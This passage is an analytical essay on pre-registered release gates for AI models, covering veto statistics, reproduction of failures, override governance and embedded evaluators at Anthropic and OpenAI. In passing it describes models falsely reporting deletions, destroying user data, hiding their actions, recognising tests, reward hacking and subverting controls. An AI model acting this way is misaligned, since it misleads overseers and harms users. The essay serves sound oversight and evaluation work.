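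Single-failure vetoes make sense for behaviour the developer would tolerate only at a tiny rate. Suppose the limit for permanently deleting a user's data is one task in a million. A model at that limit has about a 0.13% chance of deleting anything in 1,312 ordinary tasks, so one deletion is strong evidence that the model being tested exceeds the limit. The evidence is weaker if the scenarios were built to provoke deletions, because an acceptable model might also fail them.

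Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. A reproduced finding multiplies the odds that it can by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the same procedure would report the finding for a model that can't. If ε is 1%, the odds rise 100-fold. Kaur warns against comparing this factor with the much smaller one for a clean benchmark, because the two concern different questions. At a release gate, a severe failure can show that the model will do something under certain conditions, but the developer still has to find out how common those conditions are.

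Before a single failure stops a release, someone other than the original tester should try to reproduce it. They should first check the tool calls and changed files to confirm that the act took place, since a model can describe a deletion that never happened. They should then rerun the task from the same starting point and with small changes of wording, and record the number of reruns. If the model repeats the act 10% of the time, ten reruns have a 35% chance of missing it, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%. If the act doesn't recur, the original failure still happened, which suggests that the behaviour is uncommon or depends on something the testers haven't identified.

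A realism check tests whether the situation could arise with the tools and permissions the model will have after launch. The model must also have had enough information to know that the act was wrong, and some acceptable alternative, such as stopping and telling the user. A scenario shouldn't fail the check just because the model wrote that it looked simulated, since Mythos 5 often reached that conclusion on invalid grounds.

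### After a failed gate

The first step after a veto is to check the test for faults, such as a broken tool or a task that permitted the act it was supposed to forbid. Examining only the failures is risky, because wrongly excusing a quarter of an unacceptable model's failures raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 23%. To guard against this, reviewers can examine a mixture of failed and passed trials without being told which is which, and remove any faulty scenario whatever its result.

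If the failures are confirmed, the developer can run a second test on the scenarios it held back and release the model only if it has at most 15 failures across all 2,624 trials from both tests. If trials are independent and the grader is perfect, this raises the miss rate from 5% to about 5.5% and lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%. The trade is very favorable to the developer, and a model that passes the first time needs no second test.

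If the model still fails, the developer has to fix it and test the result on fresh scenarios, with a new entry in the record giving the number of earlier attempts. The developer also has to repeat the tests for other behaviours, because training a model to leave passwords alone may make it give up on legitimate tasks or hide what it did. The old scenarios are still useful for checking that the known fault is gone.

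The last option is to override the gate, which can be justified, for example when the new model repairs a security flaw in the current one. But overrides contribute to the gate's error rate. If managers override one stop in five and are no better than chance at telling good models from bad, the miss rate rises from 5% to 24%. A written override would record the person responsible, the evidence that outweighed the result, any added safeguards and the date the exception ends. Publishing the number of overrides would help outsiders judge how much the gate constrains releases.

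The person who wants the launch shouldn't decide whether to override a veto. OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices* describes a Safety and Security Committee that, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. Such a committee could rule on overrides. It could also hold back a model that passed the gate if staff presented other evidence against release.

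### Evaluators inside the companies

If only the developer holds the record, nobody else can tell when it was written or how many candidates failed before one passed. An outside evaluator could keep a dated copy, hold the second set of scenarios and report the number of attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies in autumn 2026, though neither announced that they would do this.

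Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the evaluator more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

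Those terms would probably allow METR to report that Anthropic had changed a limit after seeing a result. But CNA describes only a power to publish, and a critical report may appear after the release.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The terms appear in thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines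 to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's work is the closest to release gates. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment and will give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee.

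One of Transluce's restrictions is that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This would be a serious problem for anyone auditing a gate, because a candidate that fails the gate and never launches is such a model. The public would hear only about the candidates that passed. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it will include information on how evaluation results affect release decisions.

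Critics say that OpenAI has fallen short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote where OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the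 check that a pre-registered gate needs most.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix a problem before the findings appear. This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. But a report about a gate must still include the original failure after the fix, or readers will think the model passed at the first attempt.

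### Objections to fixed rules

A fixed rule covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to list. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have passed a registered gate with no test for sycophancy, just as it passed OpenAI's own checks. The usual reply is that the gate should be a minimum, so that a developer can use unlisted evidence to block a model that passed but not to release one that failed.

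This reply is right but incomplete. If staff can stop a launch on any grounds, false alarms will rise, so a concern the rule doesn't list needs to meet its own standard, such as being reproduced and passing a realism check. The GPT-4o testers had only a feeling that something was slightly off, which would have met neither requirement. The rule could give such a feeling a smaller effect, such as delaying the launch for a week while the testers try to design a test for it.

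A release gate may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer can add a gate before internal use, but training keeps producing new checkpoints, and a team that tests each of them will sometimes pass a bad one by chance.

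A second objection is that developers will train their models to pass a published test. Kaur thinks public tests will unavoidably wear out this way, and wants independent bodies to hold test sets under controlled access. An evaluator could keep the scenarios secret while the developer published the rule and a digital fingerprint of the scenarios, which would prove later that nobody had changed them. But the secrecy doesn't last, because the developer learns something about the test from every failed attempt, and its own training tasks may unintentionally come to resemble the test. A model may also learn to recognise tests in general. Using fresh scenarios for each candidate reduces the first two problems at considerable expense, but does little about the third.

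The hardest objection to answer is that a company can rewrite its rule when it becomes inconvenient. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting safety work short to stay in the race. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee expects some readers to be upset that the company's revised safety policy moves away from "hard commitments". The employee adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

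A developer needs to be able to change a bad rule. It can promise that a change will apply only to models whose testing has not begun, and publish the old text, the new text and the reason. That would stop the developer from loosening the limit so that a particular model passes, or at least make it obvious if it did. It would not stop the developer from loosening the limit before each launch, and one that is losing customers to a rival may decide that doing so is worth the embarrassment. Making the rule binding would require someone with power over the developer, such as a regulator or a board that doesn't answer to the people planning the launch.

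### Whether a binding threshold exists

Anthropic and OpenAI state no binding, pre-registered limit on misbehaviour in their recent release documents, and the EU's code of practice doesn't set one. OpenAI followed part of the method by registering forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates, but those forecasts did not set a limit for release. A developer may still have such a limit in an internal policy or a less prominent document.

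Outsiders could rarely apply a limit to published results. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.
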